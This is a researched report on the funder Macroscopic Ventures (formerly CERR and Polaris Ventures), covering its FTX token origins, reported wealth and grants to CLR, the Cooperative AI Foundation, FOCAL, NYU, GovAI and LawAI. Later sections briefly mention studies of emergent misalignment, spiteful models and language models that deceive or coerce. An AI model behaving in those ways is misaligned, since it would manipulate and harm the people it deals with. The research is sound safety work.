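# Macroscopic Ventures' grants to s-risk and AI safety research organizations

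## The funder, its three names and its money

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that funds research on AI safety, on how to prevent conflict between AI systems, on whether those systems might have welfare of their own, and on how to prevent futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. Ruairi Donnelly, an early employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, co-founded it in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and took its present name some years later. It also buys shares in companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

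### Names and stated aims

The dates of the first two names come from the edit history of the funder's entry on the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Users of the site write and edit these entries, so the dates may be wrong. Swiss register notices on the company-information site Moneyhouse are consistent with the July 2022 date, since they use the name Polaris Ventures by September of that year.

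Polaris Ventures became Macroscopic Ventures by the end of 2025, and probably during that year. The April 2026 version of its Forum entry, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, cites a page on focus areas that the funder published under the new name in 2025. A copy of the entry from April 2025, EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, still has the old name, but nobody had edited it since December 2023 and it may have been out of date. The legal body stayed the same. The register number under which Polaris appears in 2022 is also the number in OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, an extract of register data from June 2026.

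That extract describes a Verein, the Swiss legal form for a members' association, with its seat in Basel. Its statutes commit it to improving the quality of life of future generations as far as possible, chiefly by supporting research into technological risks and how to avoid them. They name artificial intelligence, decision theory and game theory, moral philosophy and population ethics, and research on setting priorities and on peace and conflict. They also allow work on animal suffering. The extract lists Donnelly as president of the board and David Althaus as vice-president, but it mixes present and past entries without dates.

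The funder's current description of itself is more concrete. *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, lists three fields: AI (governance, policy, welfare and Cooperative AI), long-term risks to society from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, and animal welfare. The profile also mentions a team of 14. The 2026 EA Forum entry has a slightly different emphasis: existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and AI welfare. It mentions compute governance (controlling who gets access to the chips that train large AI models) and information security as means against misuse.

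### The ideas behind the grants

The word "s-risk" doesn't appear in either description or in the statutes, but much of what they list overlaps with what s-risk researchers study. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. It differs from an extinction risk because it concerns a future that goes terribly for its many inhabitants, while extinction would leave no people or animals to suffer.

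Conflict between powerful AI systems could bring this about. If one system wants something from another that cares about preventing suffering, it can threaten to cause a great deal of suffering unless it gets its way. If the other refuses and the first carries out the threat, the suffering occurs even though neither system wanted it for its own sake. A cruel or fanatical ruler could also bring this about if AI made their hold on power permanent. Althaus and the researcher Tobias Baumann wrote about such people in a 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which the EA Forum entry on the funder recommends as further reading.

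People who work on s-risks mostly argue that these outcomes would be so bad that even a small reduction in their probability is worth a lot, rather than that they are likely. A sceptic can answer that nobody knows which actions today would make something so remote less likely, and that some could make it more likely. A funder that takes this objection seriously has a reason to pay for basic research first, and the subjects in the statutes are mostly basic research.

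Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and people working through them, can cooperate and avoid damaging conflict. This is a separate problem from making an AI do what its owner wants, because two systems that each serve their owners perfectly could still end up in a ruinous fight, for instance if neither can prove to the other how strong it is or bind itself to keep a bargain. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a grantmaking charity that started with CERR's money. Its mission, as quoted in EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, is to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity."

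AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems can have interests that matter morally, and what would follow if they can. If an AI system could suffer, how people train, use and delete it would become a moral question. This bears on s-risks because software is easy to copy, so a society could run enormous numbers of suffering systems without noticing that anything was wrong.

The funder's known grantees match these ideas fairly well. The EA Forum entry lists four: the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that researches s-risks and has also advised the funder; CAIF; New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which works on the moral status of animals and AI; and the Institute for Law and AI.

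### The FTT donation

Most of the original money came from a cryptocurrency token. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in February 2023, three months after FTX went bankrupt. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's digest of that report, *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX was then introducing its own token, FTT, and offered early employees the chance to buy some at 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1.

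Donnelly asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for tokens. At 5 cents each, that bought about 11.2 million. At his request, FTX sent the tokens to CERR as a grant, which is how the foundation's financial statements record them. At the opening price of $1, they were worth about $11.2 million. CERR sold tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX, and made millions of dollars. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site that also summarized the Journal's report, adds that he left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the foundation, and that a colleague had also donated $30,000 worth of FTT.

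In early 2023, it mattered whether the tokens had belonged to Donnelly or to FTX. FTX's new managers had announced in December 2022 that they would seek the return of donations and sue recipients who refused, according to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*. If the tokens had been a gift from FTX, Polaris could have been one of those recipients. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, said that they were his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds." *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a page from Halperin's firm, Mintz, adds that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. According to CryptoPotato, Halperin also said that Donnelly had intended to give part of his income to charity ever since he joined Alameda in 2017.

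Halperin's account fits the reported numbers. Donnelly gave up pay, and he bought at a price that was open to other early employees. The salary he gave up doesn't account for the remaining value of roughly $10.7 million at the opening price, which came from the gap between the price FTX set privately and the price at which the public could first buy. The gain could be described as an insider profit or as an ordinary benefit for early staff, and the Journal's headline appears with both descriptions. ABI's page has "Insider Token Prices" and Mintz's has "Employee Token Prices". The Journal probably reworded the headline at some point, though neither page carries a correction notice.

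### The money stuck on FTX

The Journal also reported two larger figures, $150 million and $30 million. Coinlive and CryptoPotato read the first as Polaris's assets. On this reading, Polaris owned about $150 million in early 2023, and about $30 million of it was in an FTX account that the bankruptcy had frozen. CryptoSlate also calls the $150 million Polaris's assets, but earlier in the same article it describes the figure as what Polaris made by selling its FTT. That can't be right on the site's own numbers, since 11.2 million tokens at $1 come to $11.2 million.

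CryptoSlate also reports that Polaris filed a court motion to unlock the account, and attributes Halperin's words about the tokens to a February 14 court filing. The other accounts mention no motion, and Mintz reports that Halperin said the same words to the Journal. CryptoSlate most likely mistook his statement to the newspaper for a court document.

According to the Journal's sources, Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for a fraction of its face value. Investors often buy claims on a bankrupt company this way. The seller gets some cash at once, and the buyer waits for whatever the court eventually pays out. Today in the Markets' *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase* calls Polaris a major creditor in the case.

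The coverage of Polaris stops in February 2023, before the claim was settled, and doesn't say whether Donnelly found a buyer. In October 2024 Judge John T. Dorsey, of the bankruptcy court in Delaware, approved a plan to repay FTX's creditors in cash. According to CoinDesk (2024), they would get more than they had expected two years earlier, but less than if they had held bitcoin throughout. The plan valued FTT at zero. If Polaris's account held dollars or bitcoin and Polaris kept the claim, it probably recovered a substantial amount. If the account held mostly FTT, selling the claim early at almost any price would have been better.

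### How much the funder has owned

Five figures for the funder's wealth are in circulation, and they vary more than tenfold within three years.

| Date | Reported wealth | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | EA Forum, citing a CLR review |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
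| July 2022 | about $200 million | EA Forum |
| February 2023 | about $150 million, of which $30 million on FTX | The Journal's report, via Coinlive |

The first four figures deserve some caution because they come from the editable Forum entry, not from audited accounts. The editors cited a review of the year by CLR, one of the funder's grantees, for the late 2020 figure. The two 2021 figures may have come from a transparency page on CERR's own website, which was in the entry's reference list, but the entry doesn't tie them to it. The 2021 figures are for equity (what the foundation owned minus what it owed), while the July 2022 figure is for assets, so they aren't strictly comparable.

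At their opening price, the donated tokens account for only a quarter of the $45 million. For the tokens alone to be worth that much in late 2020, each would have had to reach about $4 even if CERR had sold none, and it had sold some. So either the tokens it kept rose a great deal or it had other gains and gifts. The collapse of FTX can't explain the fall from $550 million to $200 million, because the lower figure dates from July 2022 and FTX failed that November.

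A foundation's wealth can be a poor guide to its grants when that wealth is "mostly illiquid", meaning that the owner can't sell most of it quickly, or can't sell it without pushing its price down. A foundation with $550 million of such assets may be able to give away only a small part of that sum, and the rest may lose most of its value before anyone can spend it. Something like that seems to have happened here within ten months.

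### Grants and investments

The funder's grants and investments don't belong in the same total, though both can serve the same mission. The funder doesn't get grant money back, but hopes it will produce research or some other public good. An investment buys the funder a share in a company, which it may later sell at a gain or a loss.

The clearest example is Anthropic, which raised $124 million in May 2021 in its Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors. Anthropic (2021) named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and CERR as a participant, along with Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and James McClave. CERR also invested in the $580 million Series B, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates to April 29, 2022. Bankman-Fried led that round, and Anthropic listed two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison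 and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. Donnelly had left FTX by then, but his foundation was still investing in the same company as his former employer.

Neither announcement gives the size of CERR's share, but most of the foundation's money must have been in something else at the time of the Series A. CERR reportedly owned $350 million that month, and the whole round, in which at least five other investors took part, was about a third of that amount.

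Grants and investments are also easy to confuse in the funder's current figures. The Idealist profile gives a figure of up to $100 million a year for both together, while the EA Forum entry puts grants alone at around $30 million for 2025. Anthropic has become far more valuable since 2022, but neither source states that the early stake now pays for the larger grants. A stake in a private company pays for grants only once the owner has sold some of it or borrowed against it.

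## What the Center on Long-Term Risk and other s-risk groups report

Most public information about the funder's support for s-risk research comes from one recipient, CLR. It started as a student group in Switzerland and moved from Berlin to London in late 2019. It was a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), until the end of 2021, when a new British charity took over its work. CLR publishes an annual review, and the British charity must also publish audited accounts.

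### CERR's support in 2020 and 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) reserves shrank in 2020. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR said it was glad that CERR had committed to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's funding. CLR didn't define the phrase, but donors who use it usually mean that they will pay in proportion to their size and leave the rest to others. CLR added that the commitment wouldn't cover all of its expenses.

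CLR had $950,000 in reserve that October and planned to spend $1.83 million in 2021. It put its runway, or how long its funds would last, at about 6.5 months without CERR's commitments and 7.3 months with them. The commitments were small at that point, since 0.8 months of planned spending comes to about $120,000. If CERR had instead promised to pay a fixed share of each month's costs, 11% would have extended the runway from 6.5 months to 7.3.

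A year later the sums were much larger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says CERR was the main reason CLR was in a good financial position, and warns that without its continued support CLR "might face serious difficulties maintaining our operations at the current level." In a footnote, CLR put CERR's grants to it at around $1,240,000, or about 68% of its planned budget for 2021. CLR didn't state when CERR paid the money or which months it was for, so some of it may have been meant for 2022. The grants equal 40% of the roughly $3.1 million CLR expected to spend that year.

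The review also reports that CLR had net assets of about CHF 2,073,000 in early December 2021, enough for 8.8 months at its expected spending of CHF 236,000 a month. But CLR was still waiting for about CHF 1.2 million of this from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about CHF 270,000 from CERR. Without those two sums, it had CHF 602,000, enough for about 2.6 months.

The amount CERR had not paid would have covered CLR for little more than a month, so in the short term CLR depended more on the other grantmaker. The warning about CERR makes more sense as a concern about later years, when CLR would have had to replace a donor that had given over a million dollars.

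### Advising the foundation that paid it

CLR's staff also advised CERR on how to use the rest of its money. They had begun by the time of the 2020 review, and planned to start recommending grants as they became better at grantmaking. In 2021 their recommendations contributed to the founding grants for CAIF and for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, and to the investment in Anthropic. CLR also has its own small grant programme, the CLR Fund, which was to stay independent of CERR.

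CLR was "ambivalent" about how this had gone. Staff were satisfied with the size and rigor of their recommendations, but they had failed to make progress on systematic investigations of whole fields and promising interventions. They had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through their existing network.

This seems to me a weakness in an adviser, though an understandable one. Advisers who mostly hear from people they know will miss good projects elsewhere and have little to compare the familiar ones with. CAIF was closely tied to CLR, since three CLR staff members formed the team that set it up. But few people in 2021 had thought much about conflict between AI systems, and CLR's network probably included a good share of them. CLR had also tried general application rounds for its own grants and reported in 2020 that they hadn't been very valuable.

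CLR's staff probably didn't formally recommend grants to CLR. The review lists the grants and investments that CERR made partly on their advice, and CLR isn't among them. The footnote about the $1.24 million says that CERR "also" made those grants, which suggests they were separate from the listed ones. But the staff were advising a foundation that paid for many of their jobs.

CLR planned to continue advising in 2022. Its accounts for the period to December 2022, which the trustees signed in October 2023, describe the advice as "in the past" but give no date or reason for its ending.

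### The people on both boards

The Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021) lists four members of the foundation's board: Donnelly, Althaus, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. All four also sat on a CLR board at some point in 2021. Donnelly chaired CLR's board that year, and Althaus was a member until December, when Vollmer replaced him. Vollmer had been CLR's director until June 2020, and Kestenholz had worked there part-time as an operations analyst.

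Kestenholz's seat was on the board of the new British charity, which registered on July 7, 2021, while CLR was still part of EAF. The charity's first three trustees were Donnelly, Vollmer and Kestenholz, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) lists their dates of appointment. If CERR's list of board members applies to that summer, all of the new charity's trustees were also on the board of its main funder for about two months.

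The board became more mixed before the charity took over CLR's work. Max Daniel joined on September 13 and Kestenholz left two days later. Tobias Baumann joined in December and Linh Chi Nguyen in January 2022, after which two of the five trustees were from CERR's board. Donnelly resigned on July 3, 2023. Stefan Torges, who had left his job as CLR's director of operations the month before, became a trustee at the same time. The charity's entry in the Charity Commission register, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, still lists Vollmer as a trustee, but it isn't clear whether he is still on the funder's board.

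Donnelly had a conflict of interest, because as president of CERR he should have wanted to fund CLR only if that was a better use of the money than the alternatives, but he was also responsible for keeping CLR funded as its chair. It may also have been hard for the staff who advised CERR to tell him that a project he liked was a bad idea, since he chaired the board above them. There's no evidence that any grant went wrong for these reasons.

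In defence of the arrangement, CLR named its chair and disclosed CERR's grants in the same review, so it wasn't hiding the connection. CLR's trustees are also unpaid. A donor who sits on a recipient's board can see how it uses the money, which is why many donors want a seat.

According to CLR's accounts, it makes all decisions in accordance with its conflict of interest policy, and the register lists such a policy for trustees. Neither document explains how the policy applied to CERR's money, for instance whether Donnelly and Vollmer abstained when CERR's board voted on grants to CLR. The rule for CLR's own grant programme is much clearer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, the programme doesn't make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects "because of the conflict of interest." The same rule at CERR would have ended its support for CLR. Nobody seems to have publicly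 put these objections to CLR or CERR, so there is no reply from either.

### The shortfall of 2023

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a short-term funding shortfall at the end of 2022, which it attributed to "recent events" in an appeal to donors. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings extended its runway to six months. CLR hoped to raise at least $750,000, which would extend the runway to nine months, and ideally $3.18 million, which would extend it to fifteen months and allow for a slightly larger team.

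The appeal didn't specify the events. FTX had gone bankrupt that November with some of Polaris's money in an account there, so the bankruptcy was probably one of them. It can't have left Polaris unable to pay, since most of Polaris's reported assets were elsewhere. Perhaps Polaris held back because it couldn't sell assets quickly or didn't know how much it would recover. Other donors may also have lost money.

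The Center on Long-Term Risk's finances recovered in less than a year. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) shows a surplus of just over £1 million for 2023, and its cash at the bank rose from £914,000 to £2.07 million.

### What the audited accounts add

The funder continued to fund CLR. All three sets of accounts state in the present tense that it provides funding. The latest, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), which a trustee signed in October 2025, calls the funder Macroscopic Ventures and notes that it changed its name in early 2025.

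None of the accounts gives the amount. The closest disclosure is a note on gifts from "related parties" (people and organizations with close ties to a charity, for example through its trustees), but it doesn't name the donors.

| Period | CLR's total income | Gifts from related parties | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,081 | £2,731,439 | 81% |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £1,631,234 | 54% |
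| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £471,584 | 20% |

In the first period Polaris was very probably one of the related parties, because its president chaired CLR throughout. If so, it gave the charity at most £2.73 million directly in those 18 months, and the real figure may be much lower. The same note lists equipment and furnishings that EAF handed over to CLR, so CLR seems to have treated EAF as a related party too, and EAF was collecting donations for CLR. Some of the money that EAF passed on may have come from CERR, so adding the $1.24 million from the 2021 review to these figures could count some money twice.

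The later rows are harder to interpret. Donnelly left halfway through 2023, and CLR may then have stopped counting Polaris as a related party. If so, Polaris's later gifts would be included in the rest of CLR's income, which rose from about £640,000 in the first 18 months to £1.84 million in 2024. But the accounts would show the same pattern if Polaris had cut its support and CLR had found new donors, which it had wanted to do since at least 2021. The drop from 81% to 20% therefore isn't good evidence that Polaris lost interest.

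CLR's finances became more secure. It had £2.52 million in the bank at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 its trustees reported enough reserves to last more than 12 months, including money that others had promised or were holding for it.

### What the money paid for

Until 2024, all the related-party gifts were unrestricted, so CLR could spend them on anything within its charitable purposes, and they can't be matched to particular projects. CLR's overall spending gives a rough idea of what they paid for. In 2024 it spent £857,000 on staff, £602,000 on rent and maintenance, and £137,000 on grants to others. CLR had also spent about £567,000 on improvements to its London office between 2021 and 2022, but it decided in 2023 to give the office up and had written off the whole sum by the time it moved out at the end of 2024.

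Most of the research concerned conflict between AI systems. CLR has worked for years on surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that developers would give an AI system so that anyone who wants to threaten it targets something harmless. If the other side then carries out the threat, nobody suffers. Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before. CLR also runs a summer fellowship, in which ten people did research under its mentors in 2023 and ten more in 2024.

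In 2025 more of the work was on actual language models. In its review of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can become malicious in general. It also studied whether training in zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

The review credits grants from CAIF and the Foresight Institute for the work on spite and doesn't mention Macroscopic. CAIF started with CERR's money, though, so its grant to CLR may have been partly a regrant of that money. CLR hoped to raise another $400,000 to hire more people in 2026 and keep 12 months of reserves.

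### The donors on CLR's website

The donor list on CLR's website named the funder later than the annual reviews and accounts did. An older version of the site's *Transparency* page mentions individual supporters and three institutional donors: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Community Foundation for Ireland. It doesn't mention CERR or Polaris. That version is dated December 2021 but lists Torges as a trustee, so someone must have edited it after Donnelly left in July 2023. The October 2026 version lists Macroscopic Ventures ahead of the same three institutions.

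The older list gave its three names only as examples. Still, it's strange that it left out the one donor CLR had said it would struggle without. CLR probably wasn't hiding the funder, because it was naming it in its accounts at the same time. Most likely nobody had thought to revise the list. Neither version gives amounts, so Macroscopic's place at the top doesn't show that it gives the most.

### Other s-risk groups

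Few organizations besides the Center on Long-Term Risk work directly on s-risks, and no grant from Macroscopic Ventures to any of them seems to be public. The best known is the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). On its *Transparency* page, CRS describes its supporters as "a diverse group of individuals" who share its aims, and says it uses donations to hire staff, fund research and cover running costs. Webster (2024) thanks the donors as a group in *2024 Financial Report*.

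CRS has personal ties to the funder's circle, though these aren't evidence of a grant. Baumann was writing for CRS when he and Althaus published their 2020 essay on malevolent actors. He is now a CLR trustee and helps decide the CLR Fund's grants.

A funder's absence from a recipient's donor list is weak evidence that it gave nothing. The older version of CLR's list omitted CERR and Polaris, although reviews on the same website mentioned their support. British charities generally don't have to name their donors, and a group that describes its supporters as individuals may still have received a foundation grant. Recipients' reports are more useful for confirming that money arrived, which the announcement of a gift can't do. But they come late (CLR's 2024 accounts appeared in October 2025) and leave out unsuccessful applicants.

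## What announcements show about the larger founding grants

Some of the funder's grants became public long before any recipient reported on them because they were meant to start something new. Three such grants made by the end of 2024 have known amounts: $15 million for CAIF, $3 million for FOCAL at Carnegie Mellon University and $1 million for a center at New York University. The funder also supported two organizations that study how to govern AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), but neither amount seems to be public.

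| Recipient | Date | Amount from this funder | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIF | May 2021 | $15 million | Commitment, paid in yearly parts |
| Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | September 2021 | $3 million | Commitment, payment dates unknown |
| GovAI | By October 2021 | Unknown | "Financial support" |
| New York University | May 2024 | $1 million | Gift to an endowment |
| LawAI | Unknown | Unknown | Past grant |

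An announcement is good evidence of what a donor wanted to build and how much they promised to give. It usually comes before the work has started, and often before the donor has paid most of the money.

### The promise to the Cooperative AI Foundation

Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, and his co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in Nature on May 4, 2021. CAIF's first website described the $15 million from CERR as an "initial philanthropic commitment", and CERR's statement there also used the word "committed". The later EA Forum entry on CAIF calls the money a "grant" and then an "endowment", and CAIF's current website uses the phrase "philanthropic endowment".

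CAIF does not have an endowment in the usual sense, which is money that an organization invests and keeps so that it can spend the returns every year. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows no endowment income in 2022, 2023 or 2024. The funder pays in yearly installments, and CAIF can spend all of the money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records a 2023 payment of £1,948,409, part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists a 2024 payment of $3.0 million and gives the four-year commitment as $11.4 million, the same sum in dollars.

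The trustees don't explain how the $11.4 million relates to the $15 million, but the smaller figure is most likely the rest of the original promise. CAIF recorded £2.42 million in grants (about $2.9 million at the time) in the second half of 2022, which could account for most of the $3.6 million difference. If so, the four years run from 2023 to 2026, and about $6 million was still to come at the end of 2024. If the four years began in 2022, only about $3 million was left.

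| Period | Income | Spending | Of which grants | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 |

Nearly all of the income in 2023 and 2024 came from the funder, and the 2022 income very probably did too. The total is about $8.4 million over two and a half years, a little over half of the $15 million.

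Some of this money arrived later than the table suggests, because charities record income once they are entitled to it. At the end of 2022, CAIF had £201,000 in the bank and was still waiting for nearly all of that period's income. FTX had failed the month before, but CAIF's cash rose to £3.6 million during 2023, so the bankruptcy at most delayed the payment. A simpler explanation for the delay is that CAIF only became a registered charity on December 12, 2022, according to OpenCharities, a site with data on British charities.

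### A foundation with more money than good proposals

CAIF also generally counts a grant as spent when it makes the offer, which can be before it pays the money, so its $500,000 grant to Stanford University for 2024 and 2025 appears in full in 2023. Even counted this way, it spent £4.17 million of the £6.76 million it took in, including £2.85 million on grants.

CAIF's policy is to keep at least three months of operating costs in reserve, or about £150,000. At the end of 2024 it had 18 times that amount. It kept its reserves in cash, with none in interest-bearing accounts. At an interest rate of 4%, the £3.6 million in its bank account at the start of 2024 would have earned about £144,000 that year, enough for another research grant.

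CAIF had planned to award up to £1.57 million for research in 2024 if it found enough good proposals. It received a little over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total. CAIF therefore turned down 99% of applicants while its reserves grew, either because its standards were very high or because it attracted the wrong applications. It seems to have thought the applications were at least part of the problem, since it made its guidelines more specific for 2025 and decided to ask only the most promising applicants for full proposals.

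Staff at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) review proposals with help from outside experts, and a committee then makes recommendations. Under the rules in the 2024 accounts, the trustees decide on any grant above £50,000. One of the larger grants CAIF lists is $450,000 for Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington and Sergey Levine of Berkeley, who are studying how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about others in conversation with people.

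Research like this could backfire. Understanding other agents well can help a model manipulate them as well as cooperate with them, and a system that can bind itself to a fair bargain can bind itself to a threat in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says it favors work that advances cooperative skills more than harmful ones, but that is hard to judge in advance because they are often the same skills. In a later round, CAIF gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring how good AI systems are at coercion, which should make the problem easier to see.

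The same round included £74,344 for a project at CLR on how models acquire goals such as spite. CAIF also awards PhD fellowships. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications for the first fellowships in 2024, giving eight of them full funding and the other eight other benefits. It has since chosen 14 more for 2026.

Cooperative AI is a small field, and some people have several roles in it. Three of CAIF's seven current advisers (Jaques, Jakob Foerster and Vincent Conitzer) lead or led projects it funded. Their grants probably came before their appointments, since CAIF planned in 2023 to give leading researchers official advisory roles in 2024.

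The funder has had a seat on CAIF's board from the start. Donnelly was one of the five founding trustees, as was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. CERR bought shares in Anthropic in the same month that it announced its support for CAIF. Amodei left the board in March 2025. Donnelly left that June, and Jesse Clifton, now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined the same day.

CAIF nevertheless reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024, unlike CLR in the years when Donnelly was its chair. CAIF may have judged that one shared board member didn't make the funder a related party. It named the funder and gave the amounts elsewhere in the same accounts.

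### Carnegie Mellon and the problem of double counting

According to the EA Forum, CERR committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon in September 2021 to help set up FOCAL. The lab works on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others do. Standard game theory mostly assumes that players can't observe each other's reasoning, but AI agents might be able to read each other's code or run as many identical copies. The lab aims to develop a theory that suits such agents and helps them avoid disastrous failures to cooperate.

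Conitzer moved from Duke University to lead it. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of his appointment, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, mentions gifts to the lab of $3 million from CERR and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). In its *Announcements*, CAIF called the $500,000 its first major grant and wrote that CERR would provide "another $3 million". CAIF's later list of grants dates its share to 2021–2025.

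CERR promised $18 million for Cooperative AI, with $15 million for CAIF and $3 million for FOCAL. CAIF also announced $500,000 for FOCAL, but that was almost certainly a regrant of CERR's money, so adding all three sums to get $18.5 million would count it twice. If both donors paid in full, FOCAL received $3.5 million.

Listing CAIF's grants next to the $15 million would count the regranted money twice. The error is small, at £2.85 million by the end of 2024, but it grows with every regrant. The £74,344 for CLR is easy to miss because CLR also gets money directly from the funder. The commitment can also appear more than once. A list that included $15 million in 2021, £8.95 million in 2023 and $11.4 million in 2024 would seem to show three gifts to CAIF, although there was probably only one.

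Vincent Conitzer's profile on Carnegie Mellon University's website still lists him as FOCAL's director. The lab has organized workshops, online seminars and a visitor program alongside its research. Neither the university nor CAIF gave a schedule for the $3 million or explained what would happen to it if Conitzer left, so it isn't clear how much CERR has paid or how long the lab can run on the money.

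### One sixth of an endowment

In May 2024, the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program (2024) announced a $6 million endowment that would turn it into a permanent center. Polaris gave $1 million, and The Navigation Fund, a nonprofit whose causes include animal welfare, gave the other $5 million. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic links to the announcement, whose title gives only the total, so a reader who doesn't read further could attribute all $6 million to Macroscopic.

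The program started in the fall of 2022 and studies consciousness and legal status as well as moral status. Its successor, the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, was due to open in the fall of 2024. The center's director, Jeff Sebo, said it would have "a permanent runway", according to Washington Square News (2024), the university's student newspaper.

This fund is a true endowment, so it provides only modest sums each year. Universities often spend around 4% of an endowment annually. At that rate, the whole fund would provide $240,000 a year, and Polaris's part would provide $40,000.

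An endowment is a slightly odd choice for a donor worried about AI. If people make the important decisions about AI welfare within the next decade, most of the $1 million will still be in the fund. But a permanent center may find it easier to hire academics and attract other donors, and this one invited further donations from the start. Philosophers are also unlikely to settle within a few years which beings are conscious.

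### Support without a published amount

GovAI began at the University of Oxford and relaunched as an independent nonprofit in October 2021. In its relaunch post, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, CERR and Effective Altruism Funds for financial support. On an older web page about conflicts of interest, GovAI listed CERR among its main institutional funders but said most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy.

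Open Philanthropy published one grant to GovAI, of $2,537,600 over two years. There seems to be no published figure for CERR, but GovAI's other funding gives a rough upper limit. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. If Open Philanthropy had given more than half of GovAI's total funding by then, CERR can't have given more than about $2.2 million. It probably gave much less, because GovAI had other donors too.

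GovAI has grown a lot since then. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CERR's early support may have helped it through the relaunch, but larger donors probably deserve more of the credit.

Even less is public about LawAI, which does legal research on AI and used to be called the Legal Priorities Project. The EA Forum's list of past grantees gives no date or amount for LawAI's grant. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* tallies its funding up to July 2022 and includes nearly 1.2 million from FTX's Future Fund and smaller sums from two other grantmakers, but nothing from CERR. This might mean that the grant came later, but it's weak evidence because the GovAI tally from the same month also leaves out CERR, which GovAI had publicly thanked.

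LawAI's core team grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends LawAI because lawmakers need its legal expertise to write precise rules that survive in court. Founders Pledge also thinks LawAI could use considerably more money. Its recommendation does not assess what Macroscopic Ventures' grant added to LawAI.

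Neither grant had an announcement of its own. One is public because GovAI wrote an acknowledgment, and the other because somebody edited a Forum entry. The funder may well have made other grants in these years that nobody mentioned.

### What the money achieved

There seems to be no independent evaluation of any of these grants. CAIF has published an evaluation of its own work up to the end of 2024. Cecilia Elena Tilli, then CAIF's associate director for research and grants, wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that many of the research projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects. She also saw "many early indications that our work seems promising."

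Most of those indications are about activity. For example, 74% of attendees of the 2024 summer school reported that it had made them more motivated to work on Cooperative AI. Applicants tend to be keen on the subject already, so a better test would be how many attendees work in the field some years later. CAIF's influence on European rules is more concrete. It took part in drafting the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and reported that later drafts included most of its proposals on the risks from many AI systems interacting.

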